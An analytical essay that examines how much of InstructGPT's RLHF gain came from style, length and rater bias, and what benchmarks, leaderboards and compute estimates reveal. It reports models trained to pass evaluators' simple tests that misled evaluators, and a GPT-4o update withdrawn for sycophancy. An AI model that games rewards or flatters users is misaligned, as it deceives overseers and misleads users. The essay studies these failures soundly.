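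The programming result is less surprising given how the model was rewarded. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, and it learned to do that. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often, so the flaw lay in the reward.

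How much of this carries over to InstructGPT depends on how hard its answers were to check. Wen and colleagues' reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of that in three minutes and have to trust the model's answer about the rest. OpenAI's prompts were much shorter, averaging 424 tokens for summarisation and 325 for questions about a supplied text, which is less than a page. Wen and colleagues also started from models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so their results cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, not the whole step from base to instruct model.

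A model can also win approval more simply, by writing longer answers. According to *A Long Way to Go* (2023), much of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and a reward based only on length reproduced most of the apparent gain over supervised fine-tuning. These results again concern the reinforcement-learning stage.

### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Paid evaluators have to guess what users want, but users' own ratings are not always a safer guide. One example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honest or sensible advice. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

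OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The automatic tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model based on the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

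Training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish figures for how much users liked the GPT-4o update, so the size of the effect is unknown. The two versions were close in ability, and both answered the question they were asked. When two models are that similar, people can easily prefer one for its tone. Tone is much less likely to determine their preference when one model answers the question and the other lists further questions, as was often the case with InstructGPT and GPT-3.

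### What else OpenAI's raters recorded

OpenAI's contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults in each response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that on closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of answers and GPT-3 models in 41%. These rates pool models of all sizes, so 21% isn't the rate for the 175B model alone. InstructGPT also obeyed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and less often failed to attempt the right task, though the paper shows those two results only in charts, without exact numbers.

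These ratings aren't fully independent of the preferences, because the same contractors gave both. They scored each answer and marked its faults on one screen, then ranked all the answers on the next. A contractor who liked an answer overall may have been less likely to mark its faults, and marking a fault would surely have led them to rank the answer lower.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models judge answers containing deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which gives some reason to worry that style swayed OpenAI's raters too. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language made the language models better judges but did not significantly help the crowd workers, so separate ratings don't by themselves remove the influence of style. OpenAI's contractors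 may well have done better than the crowd workers, because they had passed a screening test and worked closely with the researchers.

The reliability of each rating depends mostly on how easy it is to check. A rater needs no expertise to see that GPT-3 has answered a request for a story with three more writing assignments, or that an answer has five paragraphs rather than two. Invented details are harder to catch because the rater has to compare the answer with the source text, and fluent inventions are easier to miss than clumsy ones. If contractors missed a larger share of InstructGPT's inventions than of GPT-3's, the true reduction in inventions was smaller than the reported half.

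One result in the invention ratings also favours the style reading. In the paper's chart, the SFT models made up information less often than InstructGPT, yet contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to the SFT baseline. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the answers more popular but somewhat less faithful to the source, much as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Length might explain both changes. The demonstrations used to train the SFT models were short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 39 for prompts from customers. If reinforcement learning led to longer answers, they would have looked more thorough and had more room for made-up details. OpenAI instructed the contractors to mark down long or rambling answers, which should have limited the effect. It reported the lengths of its prompts and demonstrations but not of the models' answers, so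 readers can't check this explanation.

The toxicity test is better evidence that InstructGPT followed instructions more closely than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT's toxicity score changed much more with the instruction, and the scoring was done by a program that looked only for toxic language and gave no credit for a confident tone or a neat list.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

When a study has enough comparisons, a statistician can estimate how much of a model's win rate comes from style. The usual method adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

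log( P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ) = β_A − β_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here β is a model's strength after the adjustment, and γ measures how much raters reward a feature such as length. The fit can separate the two because every model writes some long and short answers. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, which is 0.41 on this scale, and the fit attributes 0.25 of that to A's longer answers. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

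AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers against those of a fixed baseline model, uses a version of this method. Developers had found that they could raise their win rates just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Those voters also respond to style, so the higher correlation doesn't show that AlpacaEval's ranking now reflects substance.

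In August 2024, *Does style matter?*, from the Arena's organiser LMSYS, made a similar adjustment to the Arena's votes. It controlled for the length of an answer and its headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B moved up. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

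The adjustment moved models by several places but didn't drastically change the ranking. Models near the top of a leaderboard have similar ratings, so small changes in rating can change their positions.

Later leaderboards have controlled for more factors. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

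These methods can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may be better because it includes a step the user needed, and adjusting for length then removes some of the credit for that help. Arena (formerly LMArena) similarly notes, about its sentiment control, that positive answers may also tend to be better. On the other hand, counting headings and tokens doesn't capture false confidence, the trait that matters most in the imitation study.

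Refusals can also affect votes, apart from style or ability, because a user who is refused gets less help however capable the model is. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines GPT-4o-mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused a few too many requests.

When a question has a correct answer, people can avoid these problems by checking correctness separately, as the human markers in the TriviaQA study did. Language models are less reliable judges than human markers. GPT-4 showed much the same preferences as the crowd workers in the imitation study, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge or safety. These findings are a reason for some caution about Vicuna's large gains on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades.

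### Can developers game a preference leaderboard?

Even when votes reflect substance, the ranking can mislead if companies get unequal chances to do well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed proprietary models to voters more often and removed fewer of them. Google and OpenAI each received an estimated fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies can use this data to train models for the Arena's typical questions and voters, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the model is better in general.

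Picking the best of many versions inflates a rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 Elo points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons with an equal opponent. That is enough to change places on a crowded leaderboard, but it is much smaller than InstructGPT's advantage of about 300 points over GPT-3.

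OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in the InstructGPT study. It trained PPO models at several learning rates and kept the versions that people rated highest. It had only a few versions to choose from, so this selection can't have added more than a small fraction of the gain.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) extends the criticism, arguing that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well a model does in long, consequential work. It seems right that they don't measure such work, because most votes follow a short exchange with nothing at stake. But reducing the votes to persuasiveness goes too far. Voters can often tell whether code runs or whether an email says what they asked for, and the Arena's ranking kept much of its order after LMSYS adjusted for style.

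### Which parts of InstructGPT's gain survive?

The instruct models improved at attempting the task, even if raters also favored their style. Anyone could see when a model failed to attempt it, a second group of contractors had similar preferences, and the demonstrations used in the first stage of training were too short for length to explain why raters preferred even the SFT models to GPT-3. The models probably also got better at following constraints, which would have mattered often because more than a quarter of the prompts in OpenAI's comparison data contained an explicit constraint.

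It's unclear how much of the 85% win rate these improvements account for. If InstructGPT won every comparison in which GPT-3 didn't attempt the task, and half of the others, GPT-3 would have had to make no attempt on 70% of the prompts to lose 85% of the time. With the few-shot prefix, it would have had to make no attempt on 42% to lose 71% of the time. Separate rankings for the prompts that GPT-3 did and didn't attempt would show how accurate this assumption is, but OpenAI didn't publish them.

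The reduction in invented facts relative to plain GPT-3 is probably real, but it can explain very little of the preference. Closed-domain tasks made up about 12% of the test prompts. Even if each avoided invention had turned a loss into a win, a 20-point drop in the invention rate on those prompts would have added only about 2.4 points to the overall win rate.

InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model is much more open to doubt. The lead came from reinforcement learning, where training against a reward model can produce bad habits, and InstructGPT also made up facts more often than the SFT model. Comparing answer lengths and independently checking the facts would largely show how much of the lead was due to style, but not completely, because nearly half of customers' prompts asked for generated text such as stories, where style is part of what the customer wants.

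The published data also can't show that 1.3B InstructGPT was more useful than 175B GPT-3 to people who needed correct information. The smaller model's answers were more often on topic, but its benchmark scores were much lower. A customer with a factual question may have done better with the larger model and a carefully written prompt.

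## How large and how sudden was the gain?

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also claims that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in model size. The claim rests on raters' preference for the 1.3B InstructGPT model over 175B GPT-3, and it holds under narrower conditions than a reader might assume from the hundredfold figure.

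### Expressing a preference gain as model size

To turn a preference gain into a size, one looks for the size at which the base model would please raters as much as the instruct model does. Let w_base(N) be the win rate, against some fixed opponent, of a base model with N parameters, and let w_instruct(N) be the win rate of the instruct model made from it. The equivalent size N′ is the solution of

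w_base(N′) = w_instruct(N)

and the gain is the ratio N′ / N. At 1.3 billion parameters, even the largest GPT-3 did worse than the instruct model, so N′ is somewhere above 175 billion and the ratio is above 135. OpenAI had no larger GPT-3 to show how far above. For 175B InstructGPT, the data show only that the ratio is more than 1.

Getting an actual estimate, and not just a lower bound, requires extrapolation. Suppose that a base model gains b Elo points with every tenfold increase in size, and that instruction training adds G points. Then

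N′ / N = 10^(G / b)

The 85% win rate of 175B InstructGPT over 175B GPT-3 corresponds to a G of about 301. The slopes in this table are invented:

| Elo points the base model gains per tenfold increase in size | Size increase equivalent to 301 points |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 10 times |
| 150 | about 100 times |
| 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 50 | about 1 million times |
| 0 | no size is large enough |

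Raters like the instruct model equally well in every row. The ratio grows only because making the base model bigger helps less and less, so a huge ratio may mostly reflect how little size helps a base model give answers people want.

GPT-3's win rate does seem to have risen only slowly with model size. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found from OpenAI's chart of win rates that adding the few-shot prefix improved GPT-3 more than making it 130 times larger did. That makes sense if a larger base model mostly writes more convincing continuations, which are of little use to a customer who wanted it to follow an instruction.

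The ratio also depends on the prompts. On the eight language benchmarks, the 1.3B InstructGPT model had the same average few-shot score as 1.3B GPT-3, so by that measure instruction training was equivalent to no increase in size. OpenAI limits its claim about cost-effectiveness to the kinds of language tasks its customers submitted. "More than a hundredfold" fairly describes one pair of models on those customers' prompts, but it would be a mistake to apply the number to exams or translation.

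### Expressing it as training compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for very different improvements, such as giving a model a calculator, showing it worked examples, or training it on human feedback. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which they define in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C and then given the improvement.
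3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the improvement helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute. For GPT-3, this calculation is almost the same as the one for size, because OpenAI trained every size of the model on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so 135 times the parameters took about 135 times the compute.

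Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, derived three very different figures for InstructGPT from OpenAI's published results: more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on three benchmarks, and no gain on many others. Most of the other techniques they surveyed had figures above 5, and many had figures above 20.

The 3,900 is the product of two lower bounds, 30 and 130. Supervised fine-tuning improved on GPT-3 with the prefix more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning more than a 130-fold increase would have. A footnote to the same passage gives 520, the product of 4 and 130. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the 4 may come from comparing the 1.3B and 6B models, and the 30 from comparing the 6B and 175B models.

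Multiplying the bounds is also doubtful, because it assumes that more compute would keep helping at the same rate well beyond the sizes OpenAI tested. A GPT-3 with 3,900 times the compute of the 1.3B version, trained on the same amount of text, would have about 5 trillion parameters, and nobody has measured how raters would like its answers. Multiplying by the gain from the prefix as well, which was more than 130-fold by itself, would make the whole step from plain GPT-3 to InstructGPT worth a factor of more than 500,000. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that combined improvements are worth much less than the product of their separate gains. They also call the preference measure overly optimistic, because reinforcement learning had trained the model to do well on that measure.

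The benchmark figure of 130 is weaker still. It comes from TruthfulQA and the two sets of summaries, where the 1.3B InstructGPT model outscored 175B GPT-3 but the scores are doubtful. The summaries also show how the unit can fail. GPT-3 did no better on them at 175B than at 6B, so more compute wasn't raising its scores, and no point on that curve matches the small InstructGPT model's higher score. Davidson and colleagues warn more generally that a high gain on a test may only mean that additional training compute doesn't help there.

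The way OpenAI trained the base models adds another bias. The definition assumes that each model makes the best use of its compute, but the 1.3B GPT-3 was trained on about 230 tokens per parameter and the 175B version on fewer than two. Davidson and colleagues point out that PaLM-540B was undertrained for its size, which made the gains they measured against it look too large. The same is probably true of 175B GPT-3, since better use of the same compute would have produced a stronger base model for the small InstructGPT to beat.

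Estimates for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, have the same problems. A direct comparison of model sizes on a hard maths benchmark gave a gain of more than 67. Extrapolating from a straight line gave 1,700, or 1.2 million when the model could also produce many answers and submit the most common one. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. The direct comparisons are more reliable, and for InstructGPT the only one on customers' prompts is between the pair of models OpenAI started with.

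### What the training cost

The cost figures are firmer. OpenAI measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a whole day. Training 175B GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model took 4.9 and PPO-ptx took 60, so the two stages together added

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

to the computation already spent on the base model.

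Davidson and colleagues estimate only 0.31%, and most of the difference probably comes from the ordinary text that OpenAI mixed into PPO-ptx. Their estimate counts the demonstrations, the reward model and the model's own answers, but not this text. If each of the roughly two million passages of text filled GPT-3's maximum input of 2,048 tokens, they would have added about 1.4% of the original training data, bringing the total to 1.7%. Mixing in the text made little difference to what raters preferred, so most of the computation in instruction training seems to have gone into protecting benchmark scores.

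The saving in compute is clearest with the small model. Training the 1.3B GPT-3 would have taken about 27 petaflop/s-days, and instruction training at the same 1.8% would have added about half a petaflop/s-day. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. The smaller model also needs far less compute to run, and instruction training adds nothing to the compute needed for each answer. Worked examples in the prompt do, because the model has to process them with every request. Davidson and colleagues estimate that answers to few-shot prompts took between 5 and 50 times as much compute on three tasks.

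However, the 1.8% leaves out human labour and experimental runs. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. If ranking the answers to one prompt took ten minutes (an invented figure), the rankings alone would have taken 5,500 hours. OpenAI also did additional runs to choose settings such as γ and β. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but doesn't give the fraction.

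Labour matters more for small models, because people take as long to write a demonstration for a 1.3B model as for a 175B one. Even so, improving answers to these customers clearly took fewer resources through instruction training than through a larger base model. A base model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would have needed about 364,000 petaflop/s-days of compute.

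### A small model had beaten a larger one in 2020

Raters' preference for a smaller model surprised OpenAI less than it might seem, because its researchers had found something similar more than a year earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by the posters. Then they collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and used them for RLHF, much as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT.

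Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3B model trained with human feedback to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model about ten times as large to the posters' own 43% of the time. Converted to Elo, and assuming Elo gaps can be added, these rates put the smaller model about 127 points ahead of the larger one.

This result is in one way more impressive than InstructGPT's, because the larger model had already been fine-tuned to write summaries and so didn't lose by failing to attempt the task. Raters also scored the summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points. The human-feedback models did better on all three, especially coverage.

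Part of the gain came from the human-feedback models writing longer summaries. At 6.7B, length explained about a third of their advantage over the supervised models. Even with length adjusted for, raters preferred the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time. The two methods also used unequal amounts of human effort. Collecting the comparisons for human feedback took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality summaries for supervised training. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better data.

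The study also contains an early sign of human preferences and automatic scores diverging. ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the supervised models. When both came from a human-feedback model, the rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A team that relied on ROUGE alone would have lost track of quality as the summaries improved.

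### Three ways of being sudden

People who call the gain a jump may mean a jump between two stages of training, over calendar time, or in what the public noticed. These happened on quite different schedules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues publish the summarisation study |
| January 2021 | OpenAI offers customers an early instruct model, trained on demonstrations only |
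| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-3.5, a newer base model |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT models become the default for OpenAI's customers |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The gain between training stages was large. OpenAI started with a finished GPT-3 and, with less than 2% more computation, produced a model whose answers raters preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contributed part of this gain.

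Customers got the improvement more gradually. OpenAI had offered instruct models in beta for more than a year before it made the InstructGPT models its default in January 2022. According to Fortune, the beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses, and customers could still choose GPT-3 after the change.

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT baseline corresponds to 176 of the 301 Elo points. If the early instruct model was about as good as that baseline, customers got the other 125 points in January 2021 and the 176 over the following year. The January gain was probably smaller than 125 points, because OpenAI had trained the early model on only some of the demonstrations. This rough estimate also assumes that customers' versions matched the research models and that Elo gaps add up, which was only roughly true of the FLAN and T0 models.

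Later gains from this kind of training were also gradual. In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, and said that GPT-4's Elo score had risen by about 100 points since its release. Schulman attributed most of that gain to training after the base model was finished, through many separate improvements to the data and methods. A gain of that size, spread over more than a year, would be hard for an ordinary user to notice from day to day.

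### What the public noticed in November 2022

Public attention did jump. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch. That would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever.

ChatGPT's developers say the model itself had not improved nearly as abruptly. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history from March 2023, Schulman says its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher, calls it "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously" and says the same basic models had been available to customers for almost a year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and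 the models OpenAI offered to programmers were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference, but that the public reaction was totally different.

These are recollections by people who worked on the product, and none includes scores. The small difference Murati described was ChatGPT's use of RLHF, but OpenAI had already used RLHF for InstructGPT. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI had released another instruct model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT, and that putting a chat interface on it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He said the earlier model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. So ChatGPT was probably somewhat better than its immediate predecessors in ways users would care about.

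The statements also compare ChatGPT with models from 2022, not with the original GPT-3. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which Schulman describes as quite good at language and code. Someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and came back for ChatGPT would have seen the effects of a better base model, instruction training and conversation at once, with no way to tell them apart. The public's surprise is therefore poor evidence of how much instruction training alone helped.

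The conversational format may explain much of the gain. A user who gets an unsatisfactory answer can ask a follow-up question or correct the model instead of starting again with a better prompt. Schulman also thought the format made training easier. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a confusing task for the people writing the training data, while most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. He credits that intuition with making the model's behavior more consistent.

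OpenAI did not expect the reaction to ChatGPT. According to Heaven, people at the company regarded it as a "research preview", and Murati recalls worrying the week before the launch that it wasn't good enough. OpenAI already had a more capable model when ChatGPT set off the surge in public attention. The company's staff had moved on to GPT-4, which had finished its original training in August and which Schulman remembers as occasionally amazing but unreliable.

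## Can capability benchmarks alone detect a jump in usefulness?

The language benchmarks OpenAI ran would not have revealed the jump in usefulness. InstructGPT's average score was within two points of GPT-3's, but raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Simple algebra can explain how both results can hold and when this could happen again.

### A simple model of usefulness

Suppose that users bring a model many kinds of task. For each kind i, let w be its share of users' requests, a the chance that the model succeeds when someone prompts it well, and e the chance that a plain request brings out that ability. Usefulness is then

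U = Σ w_i × a_i × e_i

A few-shot benchmark has its own mix of tasks, with shares v, and its worked examples make each task clear. That holds e close to 1, so the score is roughly

B = Σ v_i × a_i

The chance that a plain request works doesn't appear in the second formula, so a change in it leaves the benchmark score where it was. Here is an example with one kind of task and invented numbers:

| | Base model | Instruct model |
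|---|---|---|
| Ability with a good prompt (a) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Chance that a plain request works (e) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Benchmark score | 60 | 59 |
| Usefulness (a × e) | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The benchmark score drops by one point while usefulness rises to more than 2.5 times its old value. A gain in ability alone could not have helped these users as much, because if plain requests work only 30% of the time, even a model with perfect ability has a usefulness of 0.30.

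The same arithmetic makes the preference for the 1.3B InstructGPT model over 175B GPT-3 less surprising. The InstructGPT model's average few-shot score was 51.0, and GPT-3's was 63.1. If these scores are rough measures of ability, the smaller model is more useful once plain requests work about 24% more often with it, for example 38% of the time instead of 30%.

The gain also depends on the user's prompting skill. Someone who can make 90% of requests work with the base model already gets a usefulness of 0.54 from it. If the instruct model raises that share to 95%, usefulness rises only to 0.56. Researchers who had spent a year learning to prompt GPT-3 were therefore probably among the people least likely to notice the difference.

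Persistence has a similar effect. If a user tries three wordings and each has an independent 30% chance of working, at least one works about 66% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, that rises to 99%. Usefulness then rises from 0.39 to 0.59, a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.6, but the user of the base model has to spend more time and recognise which attempts failed.

The model leaves out the harm that wrong answers do. A base model that responds to a question with more questions wastes a few seconds, whereas an instruct model that lacks the ability to answer tends to give a plausible wrong answer. In the example, the share of requests that get such an answer rises from 0.12 to 0.33. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit rises only from 0.06 to 0.14.

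### What follows about abrupt jumps

Benchmark scores can rise smoothly even if usefulness jumps. Plotting the average score of each new model shows how well the models do the benchmark's tasks when prompted well. Usefulness could still have jumped at any point if plain requests suddenly became more likely to work.

OpenAI's InstructGPT result concerns a change in how easily people could reach an ability. It isn't evidence that benchmarks miss jumps in general, because it leaves open whether the same tests would miss a sudden gain in the ability itself. If ability in the example rose from 0.59 to 0.89, the benchmark score would rise by 30 points too. Tests might miss a sudden gain if they left out the new ability or if scores were already near the maximum, as several base models' GSM8K scores were in the 2026 study by Munjal and colleagues. Evidence for those separate problems has to come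 from other cases.

Jumps of this kind also have a ceiling. Moving from 0.3 to 1 multiplies usefulness by 3.3, while moving from 0.8 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.25. For the short requests that people typed into GPT-3, most of the possible gain may therefore have already been made. Plain requests may still fail often in newer uses of language models, such as long projects with many steps, which would leave room for another jump.

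### Were the benchmarks simply the wrong ones?

OpenAI may have picked the wrong tests, and questions closer to what customers wanted might have shown the gain. The best evidence on this is an experiment that kept ordinary benchmark questions but changed who wrote the prompts.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had 342 crowd workers answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each worker got ten questions from a pool of 30, which covered five subjects, including nutrition, US foreign policy and college chemistry. Workers could consult one language model on half of their questions. They could type anything, and the system sent the model only that text, without adding worked examples or the answer options.

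The models included GPT-3; TextDavinci, an instruct version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers; and TextBabbage, a much smaller instruct model. In a second experiment, 350 workers spent half an hour on a crossword with one of the models available in a chat window. The ± values in the table are standard errors.

| | GPT-3 | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: correct answers | 48 ± 2.7% | 69 ± 2.2% | 52 ± 2.8% |
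| MMLU: requests per question | 2.66 | 1.78 | 2.57 |
| MMLU: minutes per question | 2.09 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| MMLU: helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.52 | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| Crossword: correct letters | 55 ± 3.5% | 63 ± 2.9% | 47 ± 3.3% |
| Crossword: helpfulness, out of 5 | 1.92 | 3.14 | 2.27 |

On the MMLU questions, people using TextDavinci scored 21 points higher than people using GPT-3, a difference of about six standard errors, and they needed less time and fewer requests. Standard benchmark questions can therefore show a clear gain from base to instruct model when ordinary people query the models, so the choice of questions can't be the only reason benchmark scores stayed flat.

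GPT-3's users tried to adapt. One reported getting better results by typing the start of a statement, such as "cancer is caused by...", than by asking what causes cancer. This is a sensible way to prompt a base model, but GPT-3's users were still far behind after an average of 2.66 attempts per question.

The TextBabbage results come closest to testing whether OpenAI's most quoted finding, that raters preferred a small instruct model to a large base model, extends to what users accomplish. On the MMLU questions, the scores of TextBabbage and GPT-3 users differed by 4 points, which is within the noise. On the crosswords, TextBabbage users' letter accuracy was 8 points lower, which is also inconclusive. Yet in both experiments they rated their model as more helpful than GPT-3 users rated theirs. The small instruct model thus seems to have been more pleasant to use than GPT-3 without helping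 people get more done.

In the crossword results, TextDavinci's users rated it the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but they filled in significantly more correct letters on only one. On a puzzle from the New York Times, users of both instruct models did worse than users of the other models. Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent misinformation may be the reason. When asked which US vice president resigned from office, TextDavinci named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president.

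The gap was smaller when the system itself made the task clear. In a third experiment, 189 workers chatted with the models about everyday situations, and the system put several sample conversations before every exchange. Users found 89% of GPT-3's replies sensible, compared with 94% of TextDavinci's. They judged 92% of GPT-3's replies specific to what they had said, compared with 83% of TextDavinci's. When a user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name in all five samples, while GPT-3's replies varied and one was nonsense. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison with the quiz, but the smaller gap is what the simple model predicts when e is already high.

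Lee and colleagues also argue that a model's score without a user is an imperfect guide to how well people do with it. In nutrition, TextBabbage did worst when given the questions directly but tied for best when assisting people. This evidence is weak because each subject had only six questions, so one answer changes a model's score without a user by 17 points. The overall gap between GPT-3 and TextDavinci is much more reliable because it averages over all 30 questions and hundreds of people.

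The reply that benchmarks are the wrong tests is still partly right. A program could mark the workers' multiple-choice answers, just as it marks a model's. Automatic marking therefore doesn't prevent a test from detecting a gain in usefulness, as long as the prompts resemble what users type. The harder problem is knowing in advance to test for this. Before instruct models existed, testers usually wanted to find out what a base model could do, so it was good practice to write prompts that made the task clear.

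### Which other tests would have shown the change?

Zero-shot scores would not have detected the jump in usefulness, since PPO-ptx lost 1.2 points on average with zero-shot prompts. Although these prompts leave out worked examples, they still make the task much clearer than a plain request does.

One of OpenAI's own automatic tests did contain a signal, in a place where few people would have looked for it. In the toxicity test, the difference between a model's scores with the respectful and the biased instruction measures how much an instruction changes what the model writes. These are the differences, calculated from the scores in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

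| Model size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.039 | 0.084 |
| 6B | 0.029 | 0.308 |
| 175B | 0.052 | 0.204 |

At every size, the instruct model responded more to the instruction, and at 175B the difference was about four times as large. But a developer looking at the toxicity scores might have concluded that the model had become safer or more dangerous, depending on the prompt.

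A benchmark designed to test instruction-following would have been more direct. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The 25 types of instruction include writing more than 400 words and mentioning a keyword at least three times. The prompts are plain requests, so a model that continues them with more requests should usually fail.

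IFEval would probably have shown a large gain for InstructGPT. This is a prediction because the paper introducing IFEval tested two widely available models and didn't compare a base model with its instruct version. A base model would also pass some items by accident. GPT-3, for example, could easily ramble past a 400-word minimum. Passing doesn't require good content either, so IFEval could detect that a model had begun to follow instructions, but not how much more useful that made it.

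MT-Bench did show the jump in the LLaMA family, where LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39. GPT-4 grades the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, it agreed with human judges about 70% of the time when two models were close and almost always when they were far apart. A model judge is therefore most reliable for large jumps like this one.

The judge has to be good, though. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating list items in other words, GPT-4 chose the padded version in about 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude chose it in 91%. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. On a test with a weaker judge, a developer could have produced a large jump by making answers longer.

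Zheng and colleagues state that benchmarks like MMLU "cannot effectively tell the difference" between instruct models and their base models. Their own results support only a weaker claim, because MMLU scores rose from LLaMA to Vicuna but poorly predicted the gain on MT-Bench.

Having people vote between two answers detects the jump in usefulness most directly. The early Chatbot Arena included LLaMA-13B alongside Vicuna and Alpaca, so visitors could compare a base model with models built from it. Style also affects votes, so they are better for detecting a change than for identifying what changed.

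### What a developer could have run in 2021

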